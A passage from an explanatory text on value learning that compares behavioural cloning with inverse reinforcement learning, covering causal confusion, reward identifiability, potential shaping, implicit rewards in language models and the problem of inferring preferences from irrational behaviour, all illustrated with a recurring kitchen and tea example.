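| Error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
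| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The clone with more information predicted the recorded driver better but drove much worse on all three driving measures. The collision comparison is the least certain because the number of collisions varied a lot. The likely explanation is that past positions reveal what the driver was just doing. Someone who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so repeating the last action is correct on most recorded frames. It fails when a pedestrian steps out, because the last action was to keep driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

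de Haan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by displaying the previous action as a small number on the screen in three Atari games. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted held-back actions better and scored fewer points. Across their tests, clones that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. Additional recordings of the same kind contain the same misleading pattern, so they are an unreliable cure.

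Their own remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that gives the best policy. They can do this by running the policies and comparing their scores, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the policies disagree. Comparing scores improved the results in all three Atari games, and in two of them it completely removed the harm done by the extra number. Asking the demonstrator helped on two simpler control tasks but not on the Atari games.

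This result is awkward for value learning because the method that worked best needs a score, and a robot trying to learn what the woman wants doesn't have one. The robot would have to ask her, or watch her in conditions that distinguish the possible causes of her behaviour, such as mornings when the tea is on the other shelf.

The networks that followed a place instead of an object on the infant benchmark made a similar mistake, and so does IRL when it infers that the woman likes the left shelf. Causal confusion is therefore a problem for any method that learns from narrow observations, whether or not it represents goals.

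### When the reward is simpler than the behaviour

Assuming that there is a reward can still help an observer learn from less data. The argument is clearest when many actions are equally good, as when a maths problem has thousands of correct solutions. A clone is trained to reproduce how often the demonstrator gives each solution, although any correct one would do.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that this can make maximum likelihood, the principle behind the log loss, fail completely. Their simplest example can be adapted to a kitchen. Suppose a robot will serve many guests, and either only tea is acceptable or both tea and coffee are. The demonstrator always serves tea. If training can choose any policy that is correct under at least one of these rules, maximum likelihood determines only what the robot serves to guests it has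 already seen. A policy that serves tea to every past guest and coffee to everyone else fits the data perfectly, so a new guest might get coffee. If only tea is acceptable and nearly all future guests are new, the robot can be wrong almost every time. This can happen with any number of demonstrations if the population of guests is large enough.

A learner that considers the two *rules* serves tea, because tea is acceptable under both. It doesn't need to know which rule is true.

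A second theorem shows that maximum likelihood can fail even without an unlucky choice among equally good policies. This matters because a real network that had only ever seen tea would probably serve tea, avoiding the failure in the example. The theorem allows only one policy per rule, which picks with equal probability among the answers that the rule accepts. Suppose there are 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them and a false rule accepts 10, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. The policy for the false rule gives that answer a probability of 1/10, while the policy for the true rule gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the false rule, and more demonstrations only strengthen that preference. The chosen policy gives a correct answer only one time in ten.

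Joshi and colleagues also provide a method that works for large sets of rules. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the method gives the answer that has the most weight behind it. It then sees an answer from the demonstrator, though nobody says whether its own answer was right. It discards any rule that rejects the demonstrator's answer, and doubles the weight of any rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects its own. The total weight never increases, while the true rule's weight doubles with every mistake $M$, so

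$$2^{M} \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rules. With a million rules, the method makes fewer than 20 mistakes.

The advantage depends on the true rule being on the list. The results also concern single answers rather than long tasks, and the mistake limit assumes a demonstrator who is always right. A more general version allows graded rewards and imperfect demonstrators, but it learns more slowly and is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the demonstrator. Maximum likelihood also works well if the demonstrator's *policy* belongs to a small known set. Joshi and colleagues argue that assuming a simple reward is usually more realistic, because judging whether a solution is correct doesn't require a model of how a particular student writes.

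IRL for tasks with many steps shows a similar trade-off. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a version of IRL related to the maximum-entropy method, in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. They prove that, with $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the avoidable mismatch between the learned behaviour and the demonstrator's both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cutting an error bound to a tenth now takes ten times as many demonstrations, rather than a hundred times as many.

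The guarantee requires a model of what each action leads to, which cloning doesn't need. It also assumes that different weights produce different behaviour, so it excludes much of the ambiguity that makes rewards hard to recover. If no reward of the chosen form explains the demonstrations, some mismatch remains no matter how many demonstrations there are. The results are theoretical, and the researchers leave testing their implications for practical IRL to later work.

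Cloning reaches the same $d/n$ rate when a similarly simple formula with $d$ features describes the *policy*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, setting computation aside, IRL is preferable when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case. For example, a reward for crossing a city quickly is simple, but it produces a different route for every pair of addresses. Always going left is a simple policy that no reward based only on drinks would produce if the jars kept moving. Inferring goals can therefore take less data than cloning when people's wants are simpler than their behaviour, as they often seem to be, though a wrong assumption about rewards can remove this advantage.

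### Copying the demonstrator's mistakes

A clone that avoids all of these problems still copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Foster and colleagues don't assume that the demonstrator acts well, and their guarantee compares the clone only with the demonstrator. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) warn that a learner can replicate an imperfect demonstrator's errors, and note that some methods adjust the demonstrator's influence to reduce this.

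Suppose the woman takes the wrong jar on 3 mornings out of 100. The log loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities match hers, so a perfectly trained robot also takes the wrong jar on about 3 mornings out of 100. Its engineers could remove these rare slips by making it always take the most probable action. But if she had chosen coffee on those 3 mornings because she wanted it, the log would look the same, and the robot would stop making coffee on those mornings too. The change also wouldn't fix mistakes she makes most of the time. If she nearly always goes to the old cupboard on the first morning after a swap, the robot will go there too, because that is the most probable action.

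Better training makes this problem worse, since the clone reproduces her errors more accurately. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, and DAgger's corrections help only if she avoids the mistake when she labels the situation. Of cloning's failures, this is the strongest argument against using a copied policy as a guide to what someone wants, because it remains even when the method works as intended.

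IRL that assumes optimal behaviour makes the same error, so adding a variable for the goal isn't enough to solve the problem. To serve tea on those 3 mornings, the robot needs evidence that the coffee was a mistake, such as knowing that the woman couldn't see into the cupboard or hearing her complain about the taste.

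## Computing a reward from a model that only predicts actions

A clone's probabilities give more information than a list of actions to copy. Someone who opens the left door on 97 mornings out of 100 presumably has a stronger reason to do so than someone who opens it on 69. If people choose by the Boltzmann formula, an observer can convert these probabilities into differences in value, and then into a reward function. The clone can therefore supply a reward even though no part of it represents a goal. However, many rewards fit the same predictions, and they imply different behavior once the surroundings change.

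### From probabilities to values

Suppose the woman's tea and coffee are now behind two closed doors. The left door leads to tea with probability 0.9 and the right door with probability 0.1. Otherwise she finds coffee. She knows these odds and drinks whatever she finds. Tea is worth 1 to her, coffee is worth 0, and β is 1. Opening the left door is then worth 0.9 on average and opening the right door 0.1, so

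$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}} \approx 0.69$$

An observer who knows nothing about tea can run this calculation backwards. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\exp V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better it is than the overall value of the situation. $V(s)$ is the same for both doors, so it cancels when the observer compares them. The log-odds, log 0.69 − log 0.31, come to 0.8, which is exactly the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. A network trained to predict her choices outputs these probabilities, so it already contains the advantage of every action, although nobody trained it on values. (If β isn't 1, the log-odds give β times the difference, and the observer can't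 tell a reliable chooser with mild wants from an erratic one with strong wants.)

The economists Hotz and Miller made this inversion a standard tool in 1993. In their model, people always choose the option they like best at that moment, but how much they like each option depends partly on a random element that the observer can't see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model and maximum-entropy IRL give identical choice probabilities when the random element follows a particular bell-like distribution. The woman opens the right door on 31 percent of mornings, and an observer can't tell from her choices whether she is choosing at random on those mornings or briefly prefers that door.

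### From values to a reward

An advantage mixes what an action pays immediately with what it leads to. Opening a door does nothing for the woman in itself, and the left door is worth 0.9 only because there is usually tea behind it. The *soft Bellman equation* separates the two:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. The equation is "soft" because $V$ is a smoothed version of the highest $Q$ available, where the ordinary Bellman equation uses the highest $Q$ itself. Rearranged, it gives the reward:

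$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

In the kitchen, $V$ is 1 in front of the tea and 0 in front of the coffee. With no discounting, the reward for opening the left door is 0.9 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0. The reward for opening the right door is also 0, so all of the reward comes from the tea, as it should.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) built a learning method on this equation. Many earlier IRL methods trained a reward and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn trains a single network for $Q$. The Boltzmann formula turns $Q$ into a policy, and the rearranged Bellman equation turns it into a reward. Using one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid robot, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL, an earlier adversarial method. On a simulated hopping robot, the recovered rewards correlated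 with the true rewards at 0.99.

That correlation is impressive, but it was measured in the environment where the network learned the rewards. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, so the rewards can't simply be moved to another environment. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer with only a fixed set of recordings can compute such a reward only at points in the demonstrations, and even there only approximately, because the formula depends on what comes next.

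The kitchen calculation above also used the true $Q$, but an observer can learn only $Q - V$ from behaviour. For example, adding 5 to the value of both doors leaves the woman's choices unchanged. Kang shows that the part of IQ-Learn's objective that fits behaviour is unchanged by any such shift, even if the shift differs from one situation to the next. Only a penalty on large rewards distinguishes between the possibilities, and that penalty reflects the designer's preference for small rewards, not evidence about the woman.

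### Every behaviour has a reward

The simplest choice is to set $V$ to zero everywhere, which makes the reward equal to the log-probability itself:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This is consistent because the probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward fits the observed behaviour as well as any other. An observer can therefore get a valid reward by training an ordinary classifier to predict actions.

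The construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability. A tally of 97 lefts and 3 rights produces a reward of −0.03 for going left and −3.5 for going right. A tossed coin gets equal rewards for heads and tails. So the fact that we can compute a reward from something's behaviour is no evidence that it wants anything. Any mistake the woman makes often also gets a high reward.

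The log-probability reward is still useful if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The same paper proves that all rewards that fit the behaviour then agree on the *difference* in value between any two policies. The table gives the average reward per morning for three ways of choosing a door.

| Policy | Reward of 1 for tea | Log-probability reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always open the left door | 0.90 | −0.37 |
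| Choose as the woman does | 0.65 | −0.62 |
| Always open the right door | 0.10 | −1.17 |

The columns differ by 1.27 in every row, so they rank the policies identically and by the same margins. A robot that maximises the log-probability reward opens the left door every morning and finds tea 90 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the woman, although nobody has told it about tea. When there is only one choice to make, maximising this reward is the same as always taking her most probable action. In longer tasks, the robot can also weigh what each action leads to.

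### After a swap

Suppose somebody swaps the contents, and the woman knows it, so the right door now leads to tea with probability 0.9. The log-probability reward is still −0.37 for opening the left door and −1.17 for the right, because it doesn't depend on what is behind them. A robot that maximises it keeps opening the left door and finds tea on one morning in ten. A reward of 1 for tea gives the right door an expected reward of 0.9 and correctly predicts that the woman will open it 69 percent of the time.

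An explicit reward can fail in the same way. If an engineer wrote "left door 0.8, right door 0", that reward would fit the old mornings perfectly and still send the robot to the wrong door, because it is assigned to the door rather than the tea.

There are also many possibilities in between. Suppose that tea is worth $x$ and that opening the left door is worth $0.8(1-x)$ in itself. Before the swap, the left door's lead over the right is

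$$0.8(1-x) + 0.9x - 0.1x = 0.8$$

for every value of $x$. After the swap, the lead becomes

$$0.8(1-x) + 0.1x - 0.9x = 0.8(1-2x)$$

which does depend on $x$.

| Worth of tea, $x$ | Worth of opening the left door | Goes left before the swap | Goes left after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.38 | 0.5 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 69% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 69% | 8% |

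In the last row, the woman badly wants tea but hates the left door, perhaps because it creaks and wakes her flatmates. Watching her before the swap, for any number of mornings, would not distinguish her from the woman in the first row, who just likes the left door. The log-probability reward corresponds to the first row. The second row is roughly what a small penalty on squared rewards, one of the options in IQ-Learn, would produce in this kitchen. The penalty splits the reward between the door and the tea because two small rewards are penalised less than one large one, and the resulting reward slightly favours the wrong door.

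The general form of this ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Phi(s')\big]$$

The new reward raises the value of every action in situation $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the agent's probabilities don't change. The log-probability reward is the case where $\Phi = -V$. A reward on the tea alone becomes a row of the table when $\Phi$ is $x-1$ in front of the tea, 0 in front of the coffee and $0.1(x-1)$ in front of the doors.

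Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in economics, and later work on IRL, with proving the converse, that two rewards producing the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour in the same environment differ only by a shaping term of this kind. The ambiguity is therefore large but has a known form.

A swap is so damaging because the last part of the formula averages $\Phi$ over the situations that an action leads to. After the swap, the reward attached to the door still uses the average over its old destinations, which is now wrong. Shaping that rewards the agent according to where it *actually arrives* is harmless, because the reward for reaching the tea moves with the tea.

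### Narrowing down the reward

One remedy is to allow rewards only for situations, not for actions. In the kitchen, the woman is standing in the same place whichever door she chooses, so a reward for places can't favour choosing the left door in itself, and $x$ has to be 1.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this restriction into a practical method, AIRL. It trains a policy together with a classifier that tries to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the demonstrator is

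$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-f}}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is meant to learn the reward, and $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping. Training ends when the policy matches the demonstrator so well that the classifier can only output 50 percent. At that point $\exp f$ equals the demonstrator's probability for the action, so $f$ equals the logarithm of that probability. AIRL therefore ends up with the same information as Hotz and Miller's inversion, and any further progress has to come from splitting $f$ correctly into $g$ and $h$.

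Kang sets out when that split is guaranteed to give the true reward, apart from a constant:

- The true reward depends only on the situation, and so does $g$.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The demonstrations cover every situation, and overlapping sets of next situations connect them all. For example, if the tea and the coffee are both one step from the doors, that links them.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

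The guarantee requires all of these conditions, and the door example violates the second. AIRL's score depends on whether the woman finds tea, but her probability of opening a door doesn't, so the two can't match every morning. A method that averages over outcomes could avoid this problem, but only if the actions differ enough in what they lead to. If both doors led to tea equally often, we couldn't infer from her choices how much she values tea.

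Fu and colleagues tested whether their rewards transfer. In one test, an agent learned a reward in a maze where it had to go around a wall on the left. They then moved the wall so that the agent had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a reward for situations consistently reached the goal. AIRL with a reward for actions encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked. Both versions had a separate reward network, so this is direct evidence that making a reward explicit isn't enough to make it transfer.

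In another test, the agent was a simulated four-legged ant. The researchers learned a reward from its running, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With AIRL's reward for situations, the altered ant learned to turn around and crawl forwards on its back legs. It scored 130, compared with −59 when the old policy was copied to it. An ant trained on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward transferred only in part.

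The restriction can also make results worse. On a simulated running robot in an unchanged environment, AIRL scored 892 with a reward for situations and 1,840 with a reward for actions. If the woman does hate the creaking door, a method that allows rewards only for places will wrongly attribute her reluctance to the tea. Designers took the same kind of risk when they built the assumption that goals are objects into the inverse planner for the infant benchmark.

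Economists usually assume instead that they already know the reward of one action in each situation, called the *anchor action*. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new one is known. In the kitchen, the anchor might be walking away without a drink, if the observer knows that this is worth 0 to the woman and ends the morning. Suppose that when she is standing in front of the tea, she takes it 73 percent of the time and otherwise walks away. The log-odds of taking it are 1, so the tea is worth 1. Kang shows that with an anchor in every situation, the observer can recover the entire reward function, including rewards for actions, even when outcomes are uncertain.

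The observer has to know the anchor's reward, though, and can't just pick a convenient number. An observer who assigned a reward of 0 to drinking whatever is behind the door would get the first row of the table and predict the wrong door. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other anchors, such as a known average reward across the actions in a situation, which might come from separate records of how patients fared under standard care. The paper also warns that if people don't choose as the model assumes, the method still returns a single well-defined reward, but it may not be the one that drives them.

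The most natural remedy is more varied observations. If the observer also watches the woman after the swap and sees her open the right door 69 percent of the time, then $0.8(1-2x)$ must equal −0.8, so $x$ is 1. The observer can then predict her choices in an arrangement nobody has seen. If the left door leads to tea with probability 0.3 and the right with probability 0.6, she should go left about 43 percent of the time. A clone trained on the two earlier arrangements would have to learn this pattern on its own.

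Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if adding one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one. A second kitchen with the same odds behind each door would therefore not help, even if it looked different.

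According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an observer who can choose the environments needs few of them, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. But this assumes that the observer can rearrange the world however it likes and watch the same person in each arrangement, which is much easier to do with a set of doors than with the circumstances of someone's career.

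When none of this is possible, the observer has to act without knowing which reward is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits the demonstrations. Some choose the policy that would do least badly under the worst reward that fits. Others average over the rewards that fit, after deciding how likely each one is. The paper shows that a popular choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some behaviours over others before the observer has seen any data. It derives a formula for an average reward without this bias and shows how to estimate it from demonstrations alone.

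Averaging is a sensible way to handle ignorance. If every $x$ from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the average reward would have $x = 0.5$ and would be the same for both doors after the swap. That fairly summarizes what we can learn from the old mornings, but it doesn't help the robot find the tea.

### Rewards hidden in language models

A language model is a policy whose actions are *tokens*, words or pieces of words, so the same algebra applies. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, is a special case of IQ-Learn with no discounting and no penalty on large rewards. For each token,

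$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far. Added up over a complete answer, all the values cancel except the first:

$$\log \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \text{total reward of the answer} - V(\text{prompt})$$

This method works better for text than for the kitchen, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, while what is behind the kitchen doors can be swapped. $V(\text{prompt})$ is also the same for every answer to a prompt, so the log-probabilities rank complete answers correctly if the people who wrote the examples were Boltzmann-rational. How the total is divided among the tokens remains ambiguous. The reward can still be wrong when an answer has consequences outside the text. A model that has learned to reply "behind the left door" when someone asks for tea will still give that reply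 a high reward after the swap, unless the prompt mentions it.

Li and colleagues wanted a reward for each token that they could use for further training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short answers. To correct for this, they subtracted the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a \mid s)$$

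A token gets a high reward if the second half of training made it more likely. In one example, the question was how much someone earns for 45 hours' work when hours beyond 40 pay 1.2 times the usual rate. The researchers changed the correct answer to multiply by 2.2 instead. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens.

They then used these rewards to train four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, on the same 100,000 prompts as before. These models consistently scored higher than the fine-tuned ones on instruction-following tests. The gain can't have come from new prompts or examples, so the fine-tuned models' probabilities evidently contained information that imitation alone had not fully used.

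It is less clear that the computed reward is the one the writers had in mind. The equivalence with IQ-Learn is an algebraic identity, so it would hold even for a model trained on nonsense. Li and colleagues also prove that errors in the reward are no larger than a constant times the errors in the policy, but the proof assumes a strong penalty on large rewards, which ordinary fine-tuning does not have. The improvement in the models is better evidence than either result.

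A log-probability also depends on wording. "Tea, please" and "I'd be glad of a cup of tea" express the same want, but one may be far more probable than the other. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, measured how much this matters by comparing two ways of getting a reward from the same language model:

$$r_{\text{explicit}} = u^{\top} h(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

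The explicit reward model adds a small output layer $u$ that computes a score from the network's activations $h$. The implicit reward compares the model's probability for the answer with that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this training. The constant $\lambda$ only sets the scale. Both kinds learned from the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The implicit rewards therefore test how well action probabilities can store a reward, though they don't come from a model that only predicts behaviour.

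The table shows how often each kind ranked a new pair of answers correctly, averaged over six language models. Guessing scores 50 percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
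| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the implicit models' accuracy fell from near-perfect to little better than chance. On new subjects, the implicit models did as well or better, and they were clearly better when both kinds were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code.

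An implicit model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues found this when they tested why implicit models do worse than explicit ones. Some researchers had suspected the reason was that raising the reward of a correct answer means making the implicit model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, in general, very hard to find. The implicit model produced no correct routes, but it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model.

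A model can be a good judge of outcomes that it would almost never bring about itself, because its implicit reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ even if training multiplies the total probability of correct answers by no more than $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. If the reference model finds a correct route once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\lambda$ is 5, the trained model may still find one only about once in seven million. An assistant that can get candidate plans from elsewhere could still use such a model to judge them.

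The researchers trace the weakness to competition between words. Probabilities add up to 1, so making "Yes, I agree" more likely takes probability away from other possible openings, such as "Absolutely". Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one. An explicit model's score depends on the network's activations for the whole answer, which tend to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

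The effect was most extreme in a controlled test, where Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds reached 100 percent accuracy on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100 percent, while the implicit models scored about 2 percent. Because this is far below chance, the implicit models must have learned to distinguish agreement from disagreement, but they almost always preferred the wrong one when the wording was new.

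The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model might link more wordings to the same meaning. Competition between words would remain, though, because it comes from how the reward is computed. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes do better on new subjects.

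## Telling what a person wants from what they get wrong

Every method for computing a reward from a predictor relied on a known rule for how people choose, usually the Boltzmann formula. Even with that rule, many rewards fitted the same behaviour, but watching the person in different kitchens could narrow them down. Real people also forget, misjudge and give in to temptation. If an observer has to work out both what someone wants and how they go wrong, watching them in more kitchens is no longer enough to determine what they want.

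### Five accounts of the same mornings

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) starts by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world works. The observer can therefore predict every action correctly and would learn nothing from watching further.

Their second premise is that a policy comes from a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer has to find a pair that satisfies

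$$p(R) = \pi$$

There are two unknowns, and the observer knows only the right-hand side.

Suppose the kitchen cupboards are closed. On ordinary mornings the tea is on the left, and the woman goes left. If someone swaps the tea and coffee without her seeing, she still goes left and gets coffee. The table lists five pairs that produce exactly this policy. The last two columns show what an assistant would fetch for her if it knew where the jars were and maximised that pair's reward.

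| Account | Reward | Planner | Ordinary morning | After an unseen swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faultless | 1 for whatever she does in each situation | Picks the action with the highest reward | Tea | Coffee |
| Perverse | −1 for whatever she does in each situation | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Coffee | Tea |
| Habit | 0 for everything | Goes left, whatever the reward | Either | Either |
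| Tea-lover | 1 for tea | Heads for the best drink, unaware of swaps | Tea | Tea |
| Tea-hater | −1 for tea | Heads for the worst drink, unaware of swaps | Coffee | Coffee |

All five accounts make the same predictions, so her behaviour doesn't favour any of them, though most people would immediately choose the tea-lover account. The recommendations that follow from them cover every possible combination of drinks. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because the observer can always pair it with a planner that ignores it.

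An assistant can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Its *regret* is the amount by which its own policy $\pi_A$ falls short of the best one. The best policy for a reward $R$ is the worst for $-R$, so the two regrets add up to the whole distance from best to worst:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi_A, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi_A, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} V_R(\pi')$$

Here $V_R(\pi')$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi'$ under $R$. At least one of the regrets must be half that distance or more. Whatever the assistant does, its choice is poor under some reward that fits the woman's behaviour.

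### Why the simplest account isn't the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into the faultless, perverse or habit account. If each conversion adds at most $c$ to the length of the program, then for any pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

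$$K(\text{habit}) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p,R) + 2c$$

and the same holds for the faultless and perverse accounts. No account can be much simpler than these three. The tea-hater account is also about as simple as the tea-lover one, because a program can get from one to the other by reversing two signs.

This proves that simplicity can't single out the right account. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that simplicity counts against the right account, because a sensible description of a person's errors contains information that their policy does not. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to state how much of each price was a mistake, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their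 minds when they hear an argument.

This extra argument has little force in the tea example because the tea-lover account is short. It is more convincing for a whole person. The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right account is a single character, but they would need to know that account first.

### Possible ways out

Watching the woman in several kitchens helped when the observer knew how she chose, but not when any planner is possible. Someone who hated tea and always did the worst thing for herself would also go to the tea in every kitchen where she could see it. The behavior could also be a habit, because a "habit" can be a program that finds tea wherever it is, with no reward as an input. Moving the jars shows that she pursues tea, but concluding that she wants it takes a further assumption.

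The obvious assumption, that people are fairly good at getting what they want, rules out the perverse and tea-hater accounts but favours the faultless one, in which the woman is perfectly competent. The observer needs another assumption to balance this, for example that people care which drink they get, not which cupboard they open on a particular date.

Both assumptions are sensible, and Mindermann and Armstrong don't object to them. They argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply these *normative assumptions*, as they call them. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they presumably share assumptions of this kind. The result rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but leaves open whether adding a few simple assumptions about people would be enough.

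An observer who hears the woman say "ugh" when she tastes the coffee still has to assume that people complain about what they don't want. Speaking is an action, so her policy already includes it, and a planner that always does the worst thing would also choose the worst thing to say. The observer's assumption is usually safe, although Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

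Evidence about how she reached her decision is more promising, because the proof concerns only her policy. A brain scan might show that she expected to find tea, which would count against the account in which she made no mistake. Somebody would still have to decide whether a false expectation or a craving makes a choice a mistake.

### When perfect prediction isn't enough

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, and thinks cognitive science may eventually find that the question wasn't well defined.

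Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic that person. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of their errors, which determines what parts of their behaviour to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He thinks simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

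The problem affects explicit and direct methods differently. Anyone who builds an inverse planner has to specify how the agent goes wrong, even if only by choosing a value of β. That specification may be badly wrong, but other people can read, test and replace it. A direct predictor needs no such specification. Trained on enough mornings, it correctly predicts that the woman will go left after a swap she didn't see.

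A direct method can predict what a person will do without settling which of her actions are mistakes, but using those predictions for value learning, to decide what to do for her, requires an answer. The easiest answer is to assume that she makes no mistakes. Copying her most likely action amounts to assuming this, and a reward computed from her action probabilities can also favour mistakes she makes often.

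### Writing particular mistakes into the model

One solution is to describe common mistakes and let the observer infer which of them a person makes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of something $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when the 30 days have passed.

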